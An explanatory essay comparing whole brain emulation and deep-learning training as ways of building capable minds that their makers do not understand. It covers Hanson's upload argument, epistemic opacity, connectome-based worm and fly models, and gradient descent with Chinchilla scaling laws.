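# Capability Without Understanding in Brain Emulation and Deep Learning

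## What it means to build a mind without understanding it

A whole brain emulation, or em, is software that runs a model of one particular brain, built from a scan, so that it behaves as that brain would. Nobody has yet made an em of a human being. An artificial neural network is a very long calculation whose numbers a computer has adjusted repeatedly until the results fit a body of data. Neural networks underlie most of what people now call AI, including chatbots and the agents that write software. The two are engineered very differently, but a team could build either one without being able to explain how it produces its behavior.

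In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) described how an em, which he called an "upload", might be made. Researchers would first learn to recognise small brain units (synapses, single cells or clusters of cells) and work out a unit model for each kind, meaning a rule for how the unit's state changes in response to its inputs. Technicians would then take a real brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections. A computer running all those models together should respond to a given input much as the original brain would have, even if it got some details wrong. Nobody on the project would need to know how the brain is organised above the lowest levels, just as a programmer can move software to a new machine without knowing how the software works. The result is called an emulation because it would reproduce the internal causes of behaviour at some chosen level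 of detail, whereas a simulation, in the loose sense, need only match the outputs.

Hanson contrasted this with artificial intelligence, which he took to mean designing an intelligent system from scratch. Neural networks do not fit that contrast well. A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on a value that depends on the sum. Engineers call the units neurons, but they only loosely resemble brain cells, and a network is not a copy of anybody's brain.

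At the start, the weights are more or less random and the output is nonsense. During training, a computer feeds in a batch of examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, works out which direction of change in each weight would shrink the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. It then repeats the process with the next batch. A large network has billions of weights, and nobody picks any of them by hand. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, the data, and the measure of error, but they don't write down the method the finished network uses to translate a sentence or find a bug.

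### Four things a builder may or may not understand

"Nobody understands how it works" is a vague complaint, and it covers at least four different kinds of ignorance.

A builder may understand the small parts, such as what a single synapse or artificial neuron does. A builder may also understand the procedure that makes the system, which is scanning and reconstruction for an em and training for a network. Two other things to understand are how millions of parts work together so that the system recognises a face or follows an argument, and what the system will do in situations nobody has tried it in.

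| What a builder may understand | Building an em | Training a network |
|---|---|---|
| The small parts | Required. Researchers must first discover accurate unit models | Required, and complete, since engineers write the arithmetic themselves |
| The procedure that makes the system | Required: how to scan a brain and turn the scan into a running model | Required: how to choose data, measure error and adjust weights |
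| The internal organisation | Not required, and largely missing | Not required, and largely missing |
| Behaviour in new situations | Not required. Nobody can derive it from the structure, but the original person's character is a guide | Not required. Nobody can derive it from the structure, but tests are a partial guide |

The two columns match on internal organisation, which is why people compare the two routes. They differ on the small parts by more than the table can show. Em builders would need a great deal of hard-won biological knowledge before they could start, and an error in a unit model might ruin the result. Network designers have nothing to discover about the parts, because they specified the exact sum that each unit computes.

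Knowing how to carry out a procedure is a limited kind of knowledge. An engineer can know every step of training and still have no idea why it produced these particular weights.

It is also possible to predict a mind's behaviour without understanding how the mind is organised. People predict their friends fairly well without any neuroscience, because they have known them for years, but these predictions are least reliable in strange circumstances. If the makers of a mind understood its design, they could work out from its structure what it would do, even in situations they had not tested. As things stand, neither an em nor a trained network would be understood in this way.

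### Opacity

Philosophers of science met a version of this problem in computer simulations, which calculate step by step how a model of a storm or a galaxy develops. An em would count as a simulation in this sense. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. What counts as relevant depends on the case. For example, one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof before she accepts the theorem, while another may find the same step too trivial to need.

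A process can easily be opaque in this sense. The inner workings of a laptop are opaque to most people who own one, and so is the way a bookbinder binds a book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013). Studying electronics or bookbinding would help. Humphreys therefore defined a second notion. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. He thought most simulations were essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats essential opacity as different in kind from ordinary opacity. The obstacle is the observer's nature, so it applies to every creature of that kind, however well trained or patient.

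It matters whether ems and neural networks are just not yet understood or are impossible for people to understand. If the relevant elements of an em are all the updates of all its synapses, then the em is essentially opaque to people, because nobody could check them all in a lifetime. The same is true of a large network if its relevant elements are all its multiplications. But people might still be able to understand how an em or a network is organised.

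Humphreys takes an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. Suppose someone knew everything about water molecules and had a computer that could follow each molecule in a glass. Weinberg said they would have only a mountain of computer tape, with no obvious way to find turbulence or temperature in it. Someone with a perfect brain scan or a full list of a network's weights is in much the same position, and may know every part without being able to explain the whole. Physicists do have the concepts of turbulence and temperature, though they did not get them by reading the tape. No definition can settle whether a brain or a trained network also has a higher-level description short enough for people to use. Humphreys doubted that at least some simulations of many interacting agents have one, because he thought people could reach their large-scale patterns only by running the program.

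Other philosophers have found his definition a poor fit. Claus Beisbart treats opacity as a matter of degree, so that a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. That seems closer to what people mean when they call a network a black box, and it allows for a method to become less opaque. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limits of the person studying them.

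For ems and networks, the relevant sense of opacity is narrower than Humphreys's and close to Beisbart's. A system is opaque in this sense when the people who build or use it cannot say how its internal organisation produces what it does. Interpretability research tries to reduce opacity by working out, after training, what a network's internal parts compute.

An opaque system may still be reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek hold that scientists can be justified in trusting a simulation's results if the process behind them yields trustworthy results most of the time, even when nobody can inspect that process. People trust aspirin on similar grounds. This justification is weaker for cases nobody has tested. Even a typical piece of scientific software, which people write line by line, has more than a hundred million possible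 paths through it, far too many to test one by one, as John Symons and Jack Horner point out in work that the same entry quotes.

### Turing's pupil and Dennett's two inversions

The idea that a machine's makers might not know what goes on inside it is about as old as the idea of machine intelligence. Turing (1950) wanted a computer that could pass for a human in written conversation, and he guessed that about a billion binary digits of storage would be enough. He programmed about a thousand digits a day. He estimated that at this rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they discarded none of their work, so he thought a quicker method was desirable.

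Turing suggested writing a simple program resembling a child's mind and then educating it. The experimenter would try one such "child machine", see how well it learned, alter it and try again, a process Turing compared to evolution with a more intelligent judge. He described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and he thought a random element would probably help. A consequence of this approach is that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although still able to some extent to predict what the pupil will do. Turing contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

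Someone who trains a neural network is in a recognisably similar situation, although Turing had in mind rewards, punishments and orders in a symbolic language, not the automatic adjustment of billions of weights. His qualifier "to some extent" matters because he had an example of prediction failing completely. On the Manchester computer he had set up a small program, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not yet tried. Turing understood the program because he had written it, but it was opaque to an observer who saw only its replies, however many they collected.

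In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared Turing to Darwin. A hostile critic of Darwin had complained in 1868 that, if natural selection were true, a perfect machine could come into being without anyone knowing how to build it. Dennett thought this was a fair summary of the theory, and true, since evolution produced eyes and wings with no designer who understood them. He credited Turing with a similar inversion, that a perfect computing machine does not need to know what arithmetic is. Before electronic computers, human clerks did scientific calculations, and many of them had degrees in mathematics. Turing showed that the work did not require such knowledge. Dennett called this "competence without comprehension". His example from nature is the cuckoo chick, which gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest but has no idea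 why it does so.

Darwin's inversion concerns the maker's ignorance and Turing's concerns the ignorance of the thing made, and the two are easy to confuse. A good brain emulation, for example, would understand arithmetic as well as the original person did, but the people who made it might have no idea how it does so. Whether a trained network understands anything is a separate dispute, and Dennett doubted that there is a sharp line between devices that understand and devices that don't. He wrote that as a device's competence grows, it becomes less persuasive to insist that it has no comprehension at all. Opacity is the makers' ignorance of how the machine works, so it would remain even if everyone agreed that the machine understood perfectly well.

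### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 Hanson debated the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They disagreed mainly about "foom", or local takeoff, a very fast rise in the ability of one system or project that leaves the rest of the world far behind. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and took Yudkowsky to put it at over 10%. Hanson used ems as a worked example to ask whether the first project to succeed could take over the world, because he thought they would probably arrive before hand-coded AI, in something like two to six decades, and because they were the kind of machine intelligence he felt he understood best. He listed emulation and direct hand-coding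 as the two feasible routes, and did not include training a large network, though Yudkowsky did attack the hope of building an AI that its makers would not understand. The statistician Olle Haggstrom (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, noticed that the two men also reasoned differently, with Hanson extending past trends and Yudkowsky working forward from mechanisms.

Since then, trained networks have become the main route to capable AI, and they are opaque in much the way that Hanson expected ems to be. One question is whether this opacity makes progress gradual and distributed, with many competing builders and none far ahead. There is some reason to think so, since a team that cannot explain its own system is badly placed to make a sudden leap by redesigning it, and may have to improve it by trial and error like everyone else. Another question is whether opacity removes the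 kind of safety that comes from being able to work out in advance what a system will do. The answer to both could be yes. Fifty companies could improve their systems in small steps for decades, always within a few months of each other, without any of them being able to predict what its product would do in an untested situation.

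## How a brain could be copied without a theory of the mind

Hanson's case for emulation begins with a doubt about artificial intelligence. In 1994 he thought that designing an intelligent system from scratch might prove to be one of the hardest design tasks people ever take on, and he asked what would happen if other technologies kept improving in the meantime. Set out as premises, the argument that Hanson made runs roughly like this:

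1. Designing human-level intelligence may be very hard, so progress on it may be slow.
2. Computer hardware improves anyway, so computers may match the brain's processing power well before anyone knows how to program them to think.
3. The brain consists of small units, such as synapses and cells, which have limited internal states and limited ways of interacting.
4. Researchers can find a good enough unit model for each kind, and technicians can map one particular brain completely.
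5. If the unit models are good enough, the whole model will behave in the same general way as the original brain.

If all this holds, an em could arrive before anyone has a theory of how brains are organised on a larger scale.

The claims about AI and hardware only concern which technology arrives first, and trained networks have since settled that. The claims about brain units concern whether emulation can work at all, and Hanson had two reasons for believing them. First, ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, so what a synapse does next depends on its own state and on what reaches it. Second, brain states are stable against small disturbances, so small errors in a unit model should not ruin the whole emulation. Hanson thought these facts should ensure that a good enough model exists, though it might be hard to find. He expected casualties along the way, because an emulation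 that was nearly good enough but got something like the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

In his comparison with porting software, Hanson wrote that one can port a program without understanding it "if one understands the language it was written in". A programmer who moves a chess program to a new machine has to know exactly what each instruction does, but she doesn't need to know why the program tends to castle early. If she misreads an instruction, the new version may crash, or it may keep playing and lose for reasons nobody can trace. The brain's equivalent of that language is the biology of cells and synapses. By this argument, people could emulate a brain without a theory of thought if they had a very good theory of cells.

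Brains are a harder case than programs in one respect. People invented programming languages and documented what each instruction means, and chip designers work to stop a circuit's electrical details from affecting its logic. Neurons have no such documentation, and there was no particular evolutionary pressure to keep their chemistry separate from their computations.

### How much understanding the 2008 roadmap asked for

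Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the idea into a research plan in *Whole Brain Emulation*. They distinguished functional understanding, which explains why brain tissue is organised as it is, from detailed knowledge of how it is organised and how it responds to signals. Like Hanson, they thought an emulation needs mainly the detailed knowledge. For example, if rhythmic firing across the brain helps people bind ideas together, a correct model of the neurons would produce the rhythm even if the modellers didn't know it mattered.

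Sandberg and Bostrom thought that building an emulation would still require some functional understanding. Researchers need theories to recognise which data are relevant, and they need some grasp of higher-level phenomena to test whether a model is working. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the builders to have a broad understanding of the low levels but to be far from fully understanding the highest levels.

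Sandberg and Bostrom's plan for whole brain emulation depends on what they call scale separation, which means that large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on small-scale detail. An engineer can predict how a laser's light will grow and fade without following its atoms, and a programmer can reason about bits without following electric currents. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, because nobody can predict the large swirls without modelling the small ones. Emulation requires a scale somewhere between the atom and the whole brain below which the details stop mattering. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if someone showed that no such scale exists.

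Where emulators set the cut-off affects how much they must understand. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions. A coarse model needs less computing power but much more insight, since its makers have to know what a whole brain region computes. A fine-grained model relies on basic mechanics that physicists already understand, but it may need more computing power than anyone will ever have. Up to a point, then, emulators can substitute computing power for understanding. In an informal poll, the consensus at the workshop fell in the middle of the list, between networks of spiking neurons (cells that signal with brief electrical pulses) and models that also track the chemicals inside them.

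The roadmap includes a ladder of success criteria:

| Level | What someone would have to achieve |
|---|---|
| 1a and 1b | A list of the brain's parts and how they interact, and a complete high-resolution scan |
| 2 | A database that matches the scan to the parts list |
| 3 | A running model with a substantial range of basic brain activity, such as a sleeping or waking state |
| 4 | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
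| 5 | Activity more like that of one particular brain than of any other, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | The ability to fill a social role, such as a normal human job |
| 6b | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Being the same person as the original, or a survivor of that person |

Understanding does not appear anywhere on the ladder. Up to level 5, success means having the right data or showing the right activity.

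### From a living brain to a running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the process using present methods and includes a stage missing from Hanson's outline. Before removing the brain, researchers record its activity in the living animal. They may also switch individual neurons on or off with light to see how the others respond. They need these recordings later to set values in the model that they can't determine from anatomy, and to check the finished model.

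Technicians then preserve the brain with chemicals to hold its structure in place. They cut it into sections, often tens of nanometres thick, and image each one, usually with an electron microscope, in enough detail to show individual synapses. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Modellers give each neuron and synapse a unit model. In the simplest, a neuron accumulates input and fires at a threshold, while more detailed ones include the ion channels, the tiny pores through which current flows. The modellers adjust the parameters until the network reproduces some of the recorded activity, then run it and compare the results with recordings they held back. If the model has a simulated body, they can also compare its behaviour with the animal's. If the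 results don't match, they look for missing data or a poor unit model.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. However, the largest dense maps of mammalian brain tissue still cover only about a cubic millimetre. One from a mouse contains around 120,000 neurons, and one from a human contains about 16,000 cells, of which people had fully checked only 104. Images of a complete human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

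Researchers can preserve dead tissue and take as long as they need to study it, but recording from a living brain is harder to scale up. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The closest attempts reach about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm, usually too slowly to detect individual pulses. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult. A human emulation would therefore depend on inferring what neurons do from their structure and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably.

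The same team proposes a standard called a minimal brain emulation, the minimum a model needs to count as an emulation rather than a simulation. They consider how accurate the connections are, what share of the neurons the model includes, how varied and detailed its cells are, how its synapses change, how finely it divides time, and how it handles neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust the behaviour of whole circuits. A model at the emulation end of these scales has a complete, verified wiring map, diverse cell types, synapses that can grow and disappear, and several interacting systems of neuromodulators. A model that met the standard might still be inaccurate. When the team rated existing brain models on ten dimensions, none scored highly on all of them.

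Sandberg and Bostrom also define the distinction between emulation and simulation mathematically in a footnote. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t and I its input. Its next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state X and its own rule F simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces nearly the same outputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. A language model trained on someone's diary would at best be a simulation in this sense.

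The definition is too strict if taken literally. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until the outputs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The model might then behave differently from the original, but only in ways the original could have behaved.

### A worm with a known wiring diagram

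*C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons, is the obvious animal for testing Hanson's premises. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, after fifteen years of work that included tracing neurons by hand, but forty years later nobody has faithfully emulated the worm.

Zanichelli and colleagues review serious attempts. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, produced a model worm that can crawl, but its simulated nerves drive the body without receiving sensory feedback. BAAIWorm, from 2024, adds that feedback and zigzags towards a chemical source much as a real worm does. Its developers checked detailed models of five of its 136 neurons against electrical recordings, applied the resulting parameters to the others by grouping neurons with similar functions, and used an optimisation procedure to find synaptic properties that would reproduce the recorded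 activity.

The diagram turned out to be less informative than its completeness suggests. The 1986 version was a composite of several animals, and as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. The worm also makes more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can reach cells without crossing a synapse, and existing simulations leave them out. In a 2023 experiment, Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and measured the signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals often took routes the anatomy did not predict, because some travelled outside the synapses.

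Another team trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The best network could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the error keeps falling with more data as it has so far, predicting several times further ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Even a very good version would be a simulation, because the method doesn't require the network to work the way a worm does.

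The worm is awkward for Hanson, but it doesn't refute him. Modellers don't know the strengths of its synapses, the properties of its ion channels or the effects of its peptides, and all of these belong to the low-level knowledge he said they would need. Nobody is stuck because they lack a theory of the worm's mind. The effort has also been small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. But the worm is evidence against the impression, easy to get from the 1994 essay, that modelling the units is a preliminary step and scanning is the main task.

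### The fruit fly

Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of 127,400 neurons from the connectome of an adult fly's brain, using the same simple model for every neuron. A neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts. Input from other neurons raises or lowers it, and without input it drifts back to rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, resets, and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. Firing raises or lowers the voltage of each downstream neuron, depending on which transmitter the sending neuron probably uses, and the size of the effect is proportional to the number of synapses between them. The team took the other physical constants from earlier work and left only the strength per synapse free.

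Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron called MN9 fire in every run. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When the connection strengths were shuffled at random, keeping their overall distribution the same, MN9 fired in only 1 run out of 100. The response evidently depended on how this brain was wired, not just on its overall statistics.

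A harder test involved 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding region. The team activated each type with light in living flies and noted whether the proboscis extended. The model had predicted the result correctly for 101 types, or about 95%, but only 14 types caused extension, so predicting no extension every time would have been 87% correct. The model's results on those 14 are more informative. It had predicted extension for 10 of them, and for only one type that did not cause it. Across all 164 predictions the team could check, 91% agreed with experiment, or 84% without this test and its many easy negatives.

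Earlier work had suggested that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e helped attract flies to low concentrations of salt, but nobody had described their effect on the proboscis. In the model, they inhibited MN9. Shiu and colleagues then activated them in real flies and found that they suppressed feeding, except when the sugar was strong. The model had also predicted this exception. This is a small example of copying something first and understanding it afterwards, since the researchers could include Ir94e neurons in the model without knowing what they were for.

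This is still a model of reflexes, and it does not learn. All its neurons are silent until an experimenter stimulates some of them, so it has no sleeping or waking state of its own and falls short of level 3 on Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder. The demonstration also relied partly on functional knowledge, because biologists who already knew a good deal about feeding and grooming chose which neurons to stimulate and which to watch.

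In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this brain model to a simulated body, and its chief executive announced online that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's video, which drew millions of views, shows a fly walking towards food, stopping to groom, and eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate the corresponding sensory neurons, and the brain model updates. A program then converts the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body, into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, trained beforehand to imitate real flies, move the legs.

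Critics object mainly to those controllers. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, turn commands into coordinated steps. Eon's fly has none of these neurons. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script (if dusty, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk) could replace the brain model and the video would look much the same. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that, with a body this capable, even a random number generator could seem to behave like a fly.

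Eon Systems had conceded much of this. Its engineers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. The simulation largely lacks learning and internal states such as hunger, and its vision has little effect on what the fly does. The chief executive has since said that uploading comes in degrees. The 2008 ladder also has degrees, but the demonstration doesn't reach a higher rung, because putting Shiu's brain model in a body doesn't make the model more faithful to a fly's brain.

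By September 2026 researchers had mapped a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord. The map covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and hobbyists soon had it playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. In Beat Saber, players slash at blocks in time to music. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration said that it was overtrained on a single track and didn't work on others.

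### What a wiring map leaves open

One of the fly model's mistakes helps explain why wiring doesn't fully determine function. A cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it doesn't in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by silencing another neuron that normally inhibits the feeding circuit. In the model every neuron is silent at rest, so there is no inhibition to remove. The prediction can fail even if every connection is correct, because the wiring map doesn't show how active the cells normally are.

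The model also failed to predict that another cell type, Usnea, is necessary for normal feeding. The team guessed that Usnea communicates through neuropeptides. When they disabled a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, only in Usnea, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. An electron microscope shows a synapse's shape but very little about its receptors or the chemicals it uses, so two circuits could look identical in a scan but respond differently to the same input.

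Recordings of activity narrow the possibilities, but many combinations of synaptic strengths and cell properties can produce the same recorded activity. Brains with these different combinations may respond differently when the animal meets something new. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments that interfere with neurons, and data on activity and wiring from the same individual. Such data are very rare, but Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* mentions a preliminary dataset from a single larval zebrafish. Expansion microscopy is also promising. It swells the tissue until light microscopes can resolve synapses, and it preserves molecular labels that electron microscopy loses.

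Even if all this succeeded and a model had every synaptic strength right on the day of the scan, the synapses of a living brain would have kept changing. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the LessWrong user djbinder (2026) separates scanning a brain from learning the rules by which neurons compute and change, and argues that the rules for change are the critical uncertainty. Biophysicists know a lot about how a neuron responds to input within milliseconds. But synapses also strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and form and disappear over days and weeks. Scientists have characterised these slower processes less well, and they depend on more complicated molecular machinery, including gene expression and protein synthesis.

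Most brain models leave out slow changes and keep synapses fixed. An artificial network can be useful with fixed weights because its engineers separate training from use, but a brain learns as it runs. djbinder expects that an emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but would form no new memories. The rules for how synapses change are also hard to measure. To learn how a synapse changes over a day, a researcher would want to examine it in molecular detail at the beginning and the end, but the methods that show such detail destroy the tissue. Scientists can experiment on neurons grown in a dish instead, though these may not behave as they would in a brain. djbinder estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but doesn't know how many are needed. Most of that might be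 a one-time cost, since people probably differ more in their wiring than in these rules.

djbinder reasons from drugs and genetics about how much an error in the rules would matter. Antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines make it harder to form memories, and a difference of one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. But people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still talk and reason. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore be coherent and recognisable at first, then drift away from the original person, as someone might change after years on a strong drug. This is an analogy, and nobody has run an emulation for long enough to check it.

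Hanson's appeal to the stability of brains is weaker when the error is in a learning rule. Stability explains why a knock or a stray pulse doesn't disrupt a person's thinking. But an error in a learning rule affects a great many synapses every day, and each day's changes become the starting point for the next day's. A unit model could therefore be accurate enough to emulate a brain through a conversation but far too inaccurate to emulate it for a year.

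### Birds and fidelity

Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in the 2008 debate, has used the history of flight to argue against hoping to copy what one doesn't understand. People who tried to fly by imitating the visible features of birds, such as feathers and flapping, failed because they didn't know which features mattered. Engineers succeeded once they understood lift and control, and their machines don't look much like birds. A cell-by-cell copy of a bird would presumably fly, but anyone able to make one would probably have learned enough to build an aeroplane long before.

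This prediction about order looks half right. Machines that do intellectual work did arrive before emulations, and djbinder reports expert estimates that a human emulation will arrive in the mid-2040s at the earliest, without help from much more advanced AI. But the engineers who trained those machines built capable AI without copying a brain and without a theory of intelligence comparable to aerodynamics.

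Using the comparison to argue that copying cannot work overlooks the purpose of a copy. The aviators would have accepted any machine that flew, but brain emulation researchers want a particular brain to keep working as it did, so they judge a model by its fidelity. Carboncopies Foundation criticizes the virtual fly on the same grounds, arguing that an emulation should be judged by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, not by how quickly it finds food. A researcher can compare the two sets of patterns without knowing why they work.

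This reply answers only part of the objection. No copy will include everything, so emulators have to decide what to leave out. The aviators got this kind of decision wrong, and worm modellers who left out neuropeptides may have too. To decide well, a team needs to know which details affect behaviour, but it can learn that from experiments in small animals, without a theory of the mind.

The evidence so far suggests Hanson was right that a brain can be copied without a high-level theory of the mind, at least for reflexes in a fly. Shiu's team had no account of how a fly's mind works, and the reasons they could suggest for their model's errors involved chemistry and resting activity. Hanson was also right to insist on a low-level theory, but he gave little idea of how extensive it would have to be. Nobody yet has the low-level theory needed to copy synapses that change over days.

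## How training produces abilities that nobody designed

Brain emulators still lack a good rule for how synapses change over days. Engineers who train neural networks don't have this problem, because they write the rule for changing the weights themselves, and it fits on one line:

w ← w − η∇L

Here w stands for all the weights and L for the error. The gradient, ∇L, lists the rate at which the error would rise if each weight alone increased slightly. The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the size of each step. Because of the minus sign, every weight moves in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure is called gradient descent.

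In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list four ingredients of a deep learning system: the architecture (the arrangement of layers), the data, the measure of error, and the update rule with its starting values. Engineers choose all four. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges describes gradient descent as a search in which people specify a problem and the computer finds a solution they may not understand. The candidates are all the possible settings of the weights, each of which is a method of turning inputs into outputs. Nobody lists them in advance, and training moves from one setting to a slightly better one nearby.

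### One update by hand

Suppose a network with two weights is being trained to double a number. It multiplies its input x by w₁ and then by w₂, so its output is w₂ × w₁ × x. The weights start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1. The only training example has an input of 2 and a correct answer of 4. The network outputs 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is 3 too low. If the error L is the square of this difference, then L = 9.

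Calculus gives the two numbers in the gradient:

- For w₁: 2 × (output − answer) × w₂ × x = 2 × (−3) × 1 × 2 = −12
- For w₂: 2 × (output − answer) × w₁ × x = 2 × (−3) × 0.5 × 2 = −6

Both are negative, so raising either weight would reduce the error. With a learning rate of 0.01, w₁ rises by 0.12 to 0.62 and w₂ by 0.06 to 1.06. The output is now about 1.31, and the error has fallen from 9 to about 7.2. After twenty updates the output is within 0.01 of 4, and the weights settle near 1.29 and 1.55.

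The network now doubles any number, although neither weight is 2. Only the product of the weights matters, and infinitely many pairs have a product of 2. Training reached this pair because of the weights' starting values, and swapping those would have swapped the final values too. Nobody chose 1.29, but anyone can see what the network does by multiplying the two weights.

A language model with hundreds of billions of weights learns by a refined version of the same rule. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text, and its error is high when it gives the true next token a low probability. The computer calculates the gradient by working backwards from the output, layer by layer, and averages it over a large batch of text.

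Even in the tiny network, the right change to w₁ depended on w₂, and in a large network the right change to each weight depends on a vast number of others. Real networks also apply a simple non-linear step after each sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, so the layers don't collapse into a single multiplication. As a result, nobody can work out what the network does with a shortcut like multiplying 1.29 by 1.55.

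The two-weight network learned from one example to double every number only because all it can do is multiply by a constant. A large network can do far more, so it could fit its training examples in countless ways, and the engineers don't specify which.

Learning to predict text can require learning arithmetic because, as Gyges points out, the training data include sums such as 73 + 37 = 110. Nobody could memorise every possible addition, so a network that predicts such text well needs some way of adding. Researchers who have studied the inner workings of language models think that some models turn numbers into positions on a helix and add by rotating, a method that no engineer wrote.

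### Predicting the error

Engineers can predict some things about a network before they train it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, ranging from 70 million weights to over 16 billion, and fitted a formula to their final errors:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The next term is the error added by having a limited number of weights, and the last is the error added by training on a limited number of tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

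Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more data. They concluded that developers were making their models too big and training them too little. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of this size, the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

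A loss of 1.94 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, about the same as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. Gopher, an earlier model, had four times as many weights as Chinchilla but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about the same amount of computation. The formula gives Gopher a loss of about 1.99. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

The formula came partly from theory. For simplified cases, theorists expected the two penalties to shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square roots of N and D, which would make both exponents 0.5. The team had to estimate the actual exponents from data, and they were much smaller.

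The 2022 constants are now mainly of historical interest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published figure, and found that the formula fitted them badly for two reasons. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made a noticeable difference, because the formula raises a very large number, D, to the power β. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The original confidence intervals were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. With the refitted constants, the predicted loss for Chinchilla is about 1.97.

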